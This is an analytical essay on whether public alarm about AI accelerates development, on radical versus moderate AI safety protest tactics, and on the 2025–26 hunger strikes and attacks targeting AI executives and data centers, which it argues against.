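Altman's reasoning in 2015 also assumed that nobody could stop AI. He still believed this years later, when he, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. People who fear AI have a reason to build it first if they think it is inevitable, but a reason to campaign for a pause if they think one is possible. A warning is therefore less likely to lead someone to found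 another OpenAI if it comes with a believable way to stop AI.

### When fear of AI becomes fear of losing a race

A government could follow Altman's reasoning on a much larger scale. One critic of the safety movement argues that if officials come to see AI as the key to the future, and as too dangerous for private companies, they will develop it for the military rather than regulate it to a halt. The critic says American governments have done this with every powerful new technology of the past century.

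Whether public alarm speeds AI up depends on what officials learn from it. Suppose a government thinks it has an 80% chance of winning an AI race. It values winning at 100 points, losing at minus 100, a loss of control that ruins both sides at minus 1,000, and an agreement not to race at zero. It will prefer racing to the agreement if it thinks the chance of losing control is below about 6%. If it comes to believe that winning and losing matter three times as much, but its value for losing control stays the same, that threshold rises to about 15%. So alarm makes racing more attractive if it mostly convinces officials that AI is powerful, and makes the agreement more attractive if it convinces them they couldn't control it. The rival must also be willing to agree, because a government gains much less by holding back if it expects its rival to race regardless.

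The industry's political groups use the AI race with China as an argument. Leading the Future promised in its launch release to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that promotes Trump's AI agenda, said in Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* that "America will win the AI race against China, period." *Bleeding the Future*, a page by the opposing campaign QuitGPT, accuses Leading the Future of paying TikTok influencers to spread fear of a Chinese lead and attributes the charge to WIRED.

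But few of the people making this argument seem to have reached it through fear of AI. They think AI is powerful and not especially dangerous, a view they could have got from the companies' own marketing. Trump had promised to win the race before he called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX" in September 2026. The industry was already using the China argument in August 2025, more than a year before alarm surged.

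Public alarm may still make the race argument more useful to politicians, who need something to say to worried voters. The Politico poll in which respondents split over slowing down if it meant falling behind China suggests that the argument persuades some of them. Differences between Chinese and American public opinion also make the argument easier to use. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI excited them, compared with 34% of Americans. Enthusiasm for AI products is weak evidence of what kind of treaty China would accept, since its leaders would make that decision, but the figures may lead Americans to conclude that only their own side would ever want to stop.

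### What Leading the Future was founded to fight

The claim that public alarm provokes organized opposition has the most evidence, but much of the opposition came before the alarm. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024. Horowitz said that "the future of our business" was at stake, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). Andreessen later said that meetings about AI at the Biden White House that spring had driven him to endorse Trump. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* recounts his claim that officials planned to let a few large companies develop AI under complete government control and told him not to bother funding startups. This is only his account of a private meeting, but if it's even roughly accurate, he was alarmed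 by a plan officials made when AI protests drew a few dozen people.

Leading the Future followed in August 2025. It consists of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates, and nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. One of the nonprofits, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Andreessen and Horowitz have given the network $25 million each, and Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna have given another $25 million, Gage reports. Those four people gave about half of the more than $140 million that The Washington Times says the network has raised. Other early backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

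The network's leaders described it as a "counterforce" to people who wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Less than two months earlier, the Senate had removed the state AI law moratorium that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported. The network began work in California, New York, Illinois and Ohio, and all but Ohio passed frontier AI laws within a year. Mills reported that in May 2026 the network's stated main goal was still to elect supporters of a single federal policy in place of separate state ones. This suggests that the founders were more worried about safety bills than about public anger.

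The industry's opposition complicates the argument over strategy because the early safety bills came largely from the inside strategy. Avoiding the public would not have spared the movement this opposition. An industry with this much at stake will probably fight any serious attempt to regulate it.

The founders of Leading the Future also had a model unrelated to fear of AI in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its largest donors, and Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, is also a Fairshake spokesman. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers and leading industry figures gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before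 the midterms, and describes them as closely following the cryptocurrency industry's example. That total includes Anthropic's donations to Public First, so not all of the money went to groups that oppose safety rules.

The White House was unhappy that Leading the Future supported Democrats as well as Republicans, and some saw Budowich's group, Innovation Council Action, as the solution, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched the group in March 2026, promising to spend $100 million on the midterms. It planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported. It also called worries about jobs, safety and data centers' energy use "hoaxes" on web pages it later deleted, Popular Information's *AI industry taps January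 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found.

The $100 million never appeared. By June, a video Innovation Council released in April had 15 views, and a committee with a similar name had shut down without spending anything. The group's donors remain secret. According to Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, two of its three directors are executives at the investment firm founded by Sacks, the Trump adviser who dared the laboratories to slow down. The firm said it wasn't involved and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

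Trump's measures to speed AI up also have causes other than public alarm. He has signed an order against state AI laws and supported faster construction of data centers, according to ArcaMax's report on the group's launch. He signed the order in response to the states' laws, and he had embraced the AI boom well before public alarm peaked.

### The response to Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, by contrast, opposition clearly followed public alarm. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts had 173 million views within about two weeks. Johnston (2026) reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that polling by Blue Rose Research suggested AI's salience rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. Attacks on safety advocates then increased sharply.

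Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted those of several dozen accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". These attacks had long circulated, but use of each one spiked just after Coxon resigned. The accounts promoting them included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House, as well as commentators with no known ties to the industry.

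Johnston works for an advocacy outlet critical of the industry, and he searched for accounts already pushing this message, so his sample can't show how much of the criticism the industry produced. Nearly every argument about AI safety probably became more common that week, including arguments in its favor. The timing is still good evidence that alarm set off a reaction.

| Date | What AI's supporters did | What had happened before |
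|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump | Biden officials discussed controls on AI |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launched | The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws |
| March 2026 | Innovation Council Action launched | The White House objected to support for Democrats |
| September 2026 | Attacks on safety advocates surged | Coxon resigned and public alarm grew |

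A reaction on social media would speed AI up only if it helped the opponents defeat a law that would have slowed development or win new help for the companies. In elections, at least, public hostility seems to have weakened the opponents. Leading the Future and Anthropic's rival network spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then cut back. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool, of the watchdog group Public Citizen, as saying that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In November, Leading the Future lost the few competitive races it entered.

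Innovation Council Action became more active that autumn, and its director of government affairs registered as a lobbyist in late October. An industry that can't win openly may turn to lobbying, which voters find harder to follow.

### Whether bad arguments create accelerationists

Accelerationists favor faster AI development with few restrictions. A commenter on LessWrong claimed that most members of r/accelerate, their main Reddit forum, joined because they were annoyed by extremely uninformed attacks on AI, mostly on AI art. The commenter concluded that encouraging anti-AI feeling would risk converting people to accelerationism.

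There is very little evidence for this. The commenter was repeating an observation from Reddit and didn't cite a survey. Even if members do give this reason, many may have liked AI already and treated bad arguments against it as an excuse to join. The original poster replied that r/accelerate had only about 13,000 members, while r/singularity, a more general forum on advanced AI, had 3.7 million. If hostility created many accelerationists, r/accelerate should have been bigger. That reply isn't conclusive either, since most people who favor faster AI never join a forum about it.

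Researchers could test the claim fairly cheaply by showing one group an exaggerated attack on AI followed by a correction, showing another group an accurate warning, and asking both whether they would support restrictions. But a change of opinion among Reddit users would do little to speed AI up unless it also affected who works in AI, who funds it or how people vote.

The same commenter argued more convincingly that many hostile people think the companies invented superintelligence to make their products look impressive. Johnston found a few commentators on the left who dismissed safety fears in September for the same reason. This kind of anger gives people no reason to want a pause, although it doesn't make anyone build AI faster.

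### Enmity and cooperation on safety

Here, Critch's warning about enmity matters most for relations between governments and AI companies. A coordinated slowdown needs a government to organize it and companies to reveal what their models can do, and each side would have to trust the other to some extent.

Readers of Critch's *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* disagreed about what would happen if trust between governments and AI laboratories broke down. One expected governments to cite sovereignty as a reason to limit the safety measures that developers impose on their own models. Another feared that officials would want the technology for themselves, confident that they would control it. The discussion also raised the opposite possibility, that a government at odds with the laboratories would be more willing to slow them down.

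The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic seems to fit the first prediction best, because it arose over the company's own safeguards. Campaigners didn't cause that dispute, though they could make the next one worse. Andreessen's break with the Biden administration is the clearest case of distrust between officials and the industry helping a politician who favored speed. That break began in private meetings rather than in a public campaign.

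Public hostility can do harm more directly by discrediting the companies' own warnings. When Amodei and other company heads called for slower development in September, Sacks opposed a government-led slowdown as "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. People who already think the companies are dishonest will easily believe this. After Coxon resigned, a LessWrong user noticed that many people online took his warning for a scheme to promote a share sale or win favorable rules. The user suggested that safety advocates ask for measures that would obviously cut the companies' profits, such as a law making them sell AI trained on unlicensed copyrighted work at close to cost.

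Public hostility might slow AI down, but it would also turn the companies against their critics just when some companies were asking for limits. That would matter more for the slower pace that Amodei has proposed, which needs the companies' consent, than for a treaty with inspectors, which could work without it.

### How to tell whether alarm sped AI up

AI was advancing quickly before the public became alarmed, so faster progress afterward is weak evidence on its own that alarm sped it up. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every six months instead of every seven, AI would be about two months further ahead after a year. Researchers would struggle to tell whether public alarm caused so small a change, because companies were also adding chips and using AI to do research. Amodei dates the use of AI to do research to about the summer of 2026, before Coxon resigned.

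It is easier to judge whether alarm caused a particular decision. If it did, the decision should have come after the alarm, and the people who made it should have cited that alarm in private, where they have less reason to posture. OpenAI's founding meets both conditions, but the founding of the super PAC Leading the Future does not appear to, based on its public statements.

Cryptocurrency companies built the same kind of political operation as AI companies, although hardly anyone feared that cryptocurrency would kill them. This suggests that the threat of regulation is enough to produce such an operation. Only political activity by the AI industry beyond what that threat would produce could count as a response to public alarm.

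A government program would be stronger evidence that alarm speeds AI up, for example if a country that had ignored frontier AI began funding it and cited the warnings as its reason. The most visible decisions about training since September have been to slow down, with OpenAI pausing some of its training and Anthropic delaying its next model.

A harmful effect could stay hidden for years. Altman and Musk planned OpenAI in emails that became public only in 2024, about nine years later, when the company was already leading the AI race.

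## Whether radical protest helps or hurts moderate advocates

Some AI safety advocates brief legislators, while others have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The blockades may change how the public sees the people giving the briefings. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt moderates.

Radical protest can help moderates by contrast. Someone who has just read about protesters throwing stones may come to see a group that collects signatures as more reasonable. It can also hurt moderates by association, when people who dislike the stone-throwers come to dislike everyone who shares their cause. What counts as radical depends on the audience, since Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines it by how far outsiders see a group's aims, language and tactics as legitimate.

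### Experiments on radical tactics

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people to test how radical protest affects support for moderates. In each experiment, participants first read about either an activist group that held marches and teach-ins or one that used radical tactics. They then all read the same description of a second, peaceful group. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals blocked traffic and poured animal blood on streets and meat trucks. In the climate experiment, they damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

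The table shows how participants then rated the peaceful group.

| Rating of the peaceful group | After reading about peaceful tactics | After reading about radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Identification, animal rights (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Identification, climate (100-point scale) | 53.8 | 59.0 |
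| Willingness to act, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderates in both experiments, by about 0.14 standard deviations, and the gain was equal among Republicans and Democrats. Support for the animal rights radicals themselves was 2.99 when they used radical tactics and 3.94 when they used peaceful ones, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

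Simpson and colleagues also varied how much the first group demanded. Asking for an end to all fossil fuels within a year, instead of a partial phase-out over 15 years, made no significant difference to support for the peaceful group. This result does not support the hope that MIRI's call for an international halt will make safety audits look moderate. The radical tactics also did not increase support for the wider cause, though they did not measurably reduce support for climate policy. They increased support for an organization, whereas AI safety campaigners usually want a law.

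Results from other experiments are less consistent. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people fake newspaper articles about a campaign over university catering in Britain (485 participants) and an anti-fracking movement in the United States (455). A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but only reduced support for the radicals in the American one. In six earlier experiments with Chloe Kovacheff, Willer and Feinberg had themselves found that extreme protest made people identify less with a cause, as Stanford Graduate School of Business reported. The results are compatible if people reject the radicals and then look for someone more acceptable who wants something similar.

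Simpson and colleagues warn that their design makes people more likely to contrast the radical group with the moderate one. Participants read about both groups within minutes. In real life, weeks may pass between hearing about one and hearing about the other, and people may remember only that "climate activists" threw stones. The experiments also didn't include anyone trying to persuade participants that the two groups were the same.

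### Motorways and home insulation

Social Change Lab looked for the effect in real protests by having YouGov survey about 2,000 people in Britain three times in the spring of 2022, around a wave of disruption by the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports that support for climate policies did not fall.

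That November, Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The Lab's researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and afterward. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. The survey is closer to real politics than an experiment about an invented group, but the whole country could hear about the blockade, so the researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. A United Nations climate summit was also under way that month, and people who followed it closely would probably have heard more about both organizations.

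Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a trial based on 100 mainstream British news articles about disruptive environmental protest. Researchers drew the articles at random from all those published over two years, favoring the most widely read. They compared 2,573 people who had just read one with 649 who hadn't. Readers considered the environment a more important issue, and most other effects were also positive. The trial measured opinion straight after reading, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

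Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, is the Lab's favorite example of unpopular protesters helping others. Its tactics annoyed the public, and the group declared that direct action had failed. But according to Transformer, the Lab credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which moderate groups won policy changes. Gas prices were also soaring that winter, which would have made insulation a political issue even without the protests.

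The Lab's founder, James Ozden, previously worked with Extinction Rebellion and Animal Rebellion, according to InfluenceWatch, a site critical of such groups. His background is a reason for other researchers to repeat the Lab's work, although Simpson and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method.

### Votes, donations and revolutions

Radicals' allies fare worse in elections than in surveys. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Violence by protesters lowered that share, because newspapers and politicians began talking about crime and riots instead of civil rights.

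Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of violence from that of local conditions. Riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but fewer people riot in the rain, so rainfall that week made some places calmer for reasons unrelated to their politics. Wasow estimated that the violence moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans that November, probably enough to defeat Hubert Humphrey, a longtime supporter of civil rights. The estimate holds only if the April rain affected the November vote solely through the riots.

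Haines's 1984 study found a positive effect in the same movement and decade. Outside donations to moderate civil rights organizations grew as other groups became more radical. The results may differ because worried donors could fund the moderates and ignore the radicals, while voters in 1968 could only choose a president. An AI safety group that wants donations or meetings resembles the moderate civil rights organizations, while one that wants its candidates elected resembles Humphrey's campaign.

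Advocates of peaceful protest often cite Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 major campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people and that soldiers are less willing to shoot at nonviolent protesters.

Critics object mainly to how Stephan and Chenoweth classified campaigns. A campaign counted as nonviolent if it was mostly so, which means some movements with a good deal of rioting were classed as nonviolent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied such unarmed violence separately in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) and found that riots in 103 undemocratic countries were associated with political liberalization. The data may also omit peaceful campaigns that governments crushed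 before they grew large enough to be counted. Most of the campaigns aimed to topple a government or expel an occupier, which makes them a poor guide to passing an AI law in a democracy.

Chenoweth and Schock (2015) studied radical flanks more directly, looking at 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns. They found no sign that an armed group fighting for the same cause helped, and fewer people took part when there was one.

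### What moves people to act on AI

In 2025, Social Change Lab turned to AI and, in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, listed five things that movements need: grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. It thought that AI had produced no triggering event and that people were more infatuated with chatbots than afraid of them. The cyberattacks by AI agents and Coxon's resignation have since partly provided the missing triggering event.

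The Lab followed this in March 2026 with a randomized trial that tested messages about AI rather than protest tactics. Each of 3,467 British adults read about one or more harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, environmental harms scored 100 on the index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reported an earlier test with 1,063 people, in which extinction was also the weakest theme for mobilizing people.

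Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the Lab's trial. This is some of the most direct evidence for encouraging public hostility, but people who were already inclined to act may simply have been angrier. The action was also mild. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is a much smaller step than supporting a pause.

### Whether the public can tell AI safety groups apart

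Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct and nobody can link them. He thinks AI safety groups won't meet this condition, because few people know anything about the movement and its most visible protesters will define it. Leicht recalls that AI safety suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded it, turned out to be a fraud.

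He also expects opponents to find funders who pay for both protest and policy research. He names none, but he does point to a staffing link through MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers and had begun steering young people into movement-building.

Radical and moderate protests are also linked in other ways. Michaël Trazzi organized both the fast outside Google DeepMind and the much gentler San Francisco march, where Nate Soares of MIRI spoke. PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organizations with different leaders, but a commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* doubted that disclaimers would make this clear to the public without a name change.

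In February 2026, PauseAI held a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken. About 300 people came and briefly stopped traffic on a main road, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. The speakers' topics ranged from extinction to Apple's App Store prices. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, found most of the speeches "frankly dumb". He told readers that he didn't want to lend weight to a general left-wing protest against big technology companies, Understanding AI reports.

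Leicht is probably right that AI safety groups are not very separate from one another, but it is less clear that they need to be. The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments never disowned the radicals, and participants still told them apart. The researchers think opponents who successfully linked the two could weaken or even reverse the benefit to moderates. Yet AI's supporters attacked the whole safety movement in September 2026 after one researcher resigned, with no radical protest to provoke them, so staying away from protesters would not have spared anyone that attack. ControlAI also kept adding British lawmakers to its list in the months around the London march, although most of those lawmakers may never have heard of the march.

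Avoiding association also makes it harder for groups to coordinate. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Lab's 2025 report on AI, thinks the climate movement's many factions worked well together because they agreed on one overall goal, and she suggests that AI groups meet regularly to find theirs. But opponents could cite each meeting as further evidence that the groups are linked. A workable compromise is to share a goal but not tactics. PauseAI already forbids illegal activity, and it publicly condemned violence when a reported threat from a Stop AI member sent OpenAI's offices into lockdown in 2025.

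### The hunger strikes of 2025

Guido Reichstadter stopped eating on September 1, 2025, and sat down outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing AI that endangered lives and to use its resources to end the global AI race. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei with a security guard. Two weeks later, Anthropic had not publicly responded, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025).

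Trazzi began his own fast outside Google DeepMind a few days after Reichstadter. In his opening statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he called on the company's managers and staff to do everything they could to stop the race. His specific demand was easier to accept than Reichstadter's, since DeepMind would have to stop only if its rivals did. Trazzi fainted, and ended his fast after about a week on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet fasted for longer but also stopped for health reasons.

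Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, but "actually being annoying" every day does. The three men who went on hunger strike got a lot of press coverage. But a hunger strike hurts only the strikers, while the experiments on the radical flank effect used tactics that damaged property or threatened other people. Those experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a hunger strike makes moderates look better or worse. Finding out would require surveys of opinion about moderate safety groups before and after a strike, like those done around the M25 blockade.

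Trazzi counts the strike as a success, partly because Demis Hassabis later said "I think so" when Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked him about a pause that everyone would join. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarizes the interview, which took place at Davos on January 20, 2026.

Chang had asked about a pause by every country and company. That condition was much broader than the strikers', and a promise that depends on every country commits a company to very little. Hassabis went on to say that since founding DeepMind 15 years earlier, he had hoped the world's best scientists would take the last steps toward human-level AI together. He added that a pause by one company or nation would be useless without worldwide agreement on at least minimum standards. He was describing a view he had long held, and neither he nor Chang mentioned the strike in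 that exchange. The strike may still have helped make a pause something a journalist would ask about.

In July 2026 Hassabis went further and proposed an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Berkowitz reported that when Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September essay, he added that "the details need working through". By then Coxon's resignation was a more immediate reason to speak up than a fast held a year earlier.

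The strike's influence on Trazzi's own plans is clearer. He told Understanding AI that support from Google employees had been crucial, and he designed the San Francisco march to win over Anthropic's employees in the same way.

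## Whether alarm about AI leads to sabotage and violence

Opponents of mass campaigning worry that alarm about AI leads to violence. The hunger strikers of 2025 endangered only themselves, but less than three months later OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared that an activist would attack its staff. The following April, someone shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data center, and someone else threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. There have been few attacks so far, and fear of an AI catastrophe appears to have played a part in only one of them.

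### The incidents and their motives

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees to stay inside. An internal message quoted by WIRED warned that a man from Stop AI had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", and a police radio recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI identified him as Sam Kirchner, one of its founders. The group said Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds earlier that week, and had renounced nonviolence. It had expelled him and warned the police, though it knew of no specific threat he had made. No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in July 2026, so his intentions remain unknown.

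On April 6, 2026, someone fired at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councilor, while his child was inside. Gibson counted 13 shots and found a note that read "No Data Centers". Police called it an isolated, targeted attack and had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on it that week. According to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), opposition to data centers was already widespread in the county but had never turned violent before. The attack was almost certainly about data centers, but the note isn't evidence that the shooter feared extinction, since most local opponents of data centers object to their effects on bills, water or the neighborhood.

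Four days later, a firebomb hit a gate at Altman's house in San Francisco but hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty in state court in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

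The evidence of motive is strongest in this case. Moreno-Gama was allegedly carrying a document that argued against AI, called for killing AI executives and investors, and asked others to join him, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He had also written online about existential risk and discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with podcast hosts, KRDO reported. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

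Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. She called the case "a property crime at best," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). If the allegations are true, illness could help explain why he became violent, and his beliefs about AI could explain whom he chose to attack. Police also considered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, though the call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

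Within two days of the firebomb, police arrested two other people, aged 23 and 25, on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, and released them while the investigation continued. Transformer wrote that they reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama. The motive is unknown and may have had nothing to do with AI.

AI safety groups quickly condemned the firebombing. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026). PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Fortune (2026) reported that Stop AI said publicly that it had removed both of its founders, including the hunger striker Guido Reichstadter, in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence.

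Activists have also broken the law without attacking anyone. In August 2026, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The same month, *'Regain Your Humanity'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that Wynd Kaufmyn had become the first person jailed over an anti-AI protest, for locking OpenAI's doors. A count of "extreme" acts that included both Kaufmyn's protest and the shooting at Gibson's door would not show whether AI protest is becoming violent.

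### From extinction to violence

Critics who think that warnings of extinction radicalize people have an argument like this in mind:

1. AI will probably kill everyone within a few years.
2. A small number of identifiable people are building it.
3. Voting, protest and lobbying will not stop them in time.
4. Attacking these people or their buildings would make the catastrophe less likely.
5. It is permissible to kill a few people in order to save many more.

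Some safety campaigners publicly assert the first two premises, and a frustrated activist could naturally come to believe the third. Transformer compares the remaining step to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves several. A frightened person could conclude that burning down a laboratory was the lesser evil.

The reasoning is especially dangerous because the stakes are so large. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Someone who accepts the fifth premise could therefore excuse a murder by assuming that it reduces the risk slightly. But if the attack raised the probability by the same amount, for example by turning legislators against safety bills, 8,000 more people would die on average. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the attacker can't calculate whether the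 attack would save lives or lose them.

The limited evidence suggests that violence would make matters worse. An AI company can replace an executive, and its rivals would carry on regardless. Sabotaging a building would achieve little more, since even closing one of a dozen training campuses for a year would delay frontier AI development by only about a month, by the rough arithmetic given earlier. Attacks would also win the companies sympathy and give them a reason to be more secretive. Violent protest has cost allied moderates votes before. Within days of the firebombing, some commentators were using it to portray the whole safety movement as extremist, which PauseAI complained about.

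Opponents of data centers in Indianapolis also had better options than violence. *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (Hedrick, 2026) reports that three months after the shooting, the council president planned to propose a pause on new projects. A city commission had just rejected calls for a moratorium, so the opponents had lost in one lawful forum and were trying another. The gunman does not deserve credit for this, since the opposition was strong before the shooting and Gibson did not change his position.

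Yudkowsky and Soares have both said that violence by individuals is wrong and would not stop AI. They want an international treaty that binds every developer, and an attack on one company can't produce one. Critics cite Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, where he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an agreement as a last resort. A state can announce a rule in advance, so developers can avoid force by obeying it, whereas an individual who attacks because of a private forecast gives them no rule to obey. The distinction is sound, but a reader who has despaired of governments may overlook the treaty and remember only the airstrike.

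Violence also faces a moral objection that doesn't depend on whether it works. Many people in history have been certain that disaster was near and that particular enemies were to blame, and most of them were wrong about at least one of those things. If everyone were allowed to kill because of such a belief, nobody would be safe from other people's mistakes. The rule against murder is most useful when someone feels sure that their case is an exception. PauseAI makes a simpler version of the objection, saying that it exists because everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones".

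Some skeptics argue in reverse that people who really expected extinction would be violent, so peaceful campaigners can't mean what they say. That follows only if the campaigners also accept the fourth and fifth premises. A person can be terrified of AI and still think attacking people is wrong and useless.

### Radical opinion and radical action

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko have argued for years that believing in violence and committing it have different causes. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017) describes two separate pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions, each with many people at the bottom and very few at the top.

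| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Doesn't care about the cause | Does nothing |
| Second | Sympathizes with it | Campaigns legally |
| Third | Thinks violence for it is justified | Breaks the law for it |
| Top | Feels personally obliged to use violence | Attacks civilians |

McCauley and Moskalenko stressed that people can skip levels on either pyramid. Someone can also be high on one pyramid and low on the other. After the firebombing, for example, an Instagram user asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail fund, and others posted jokes in praise of the attack. If they meant it, they were near the top of the opinion pyramid, but posting a joke is hardly action. A protester who locks a company's doors is higher on the action pyramid but may think violence is never justified.

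The Instagram comments about the attack are evidence against the theory that extinction warnings make people approve of violence. Transformer found that people who knew a lot about AI mostly condemned the attack, while the applause came from outsiders. Many of those applauding probably just disliked billionaires. However, Instagram comments are a poor sample of public opinion, and people post things there that they wouldn't defend in person.

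In an earlier study, *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (2014), McCauley and Moskalenko suggested that there may be two types of lone attacker. The first has a grievance and is isolated and mentally disordered. The second feels the suffering of others intensely and takes personal responsibility for ending it. The defense's account of Moreno-Gama fits the first type. The second type is more worrying for a movement that asks people to feel responsible for everyone on Earth, although the same feeling also leads people to volunteer for years without hurting anybody.

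Anger about AI is a poor guide to who will attack, as a simple calculation shows. In NBC's March poll, 22% of voters felt very negative about AI. The same share of all American adults would be about 60 million people. If ten of them attacked someone over AI in the next year, that would be one in six million. Even if police had an unrealistically good test that flagged 90% of future attackers and only 1% of everyone else in the group, it would flag nine attackers and about 600,000 harmless people. Each person flagged would have about a 1 in 67,000 chance of being an attacker.

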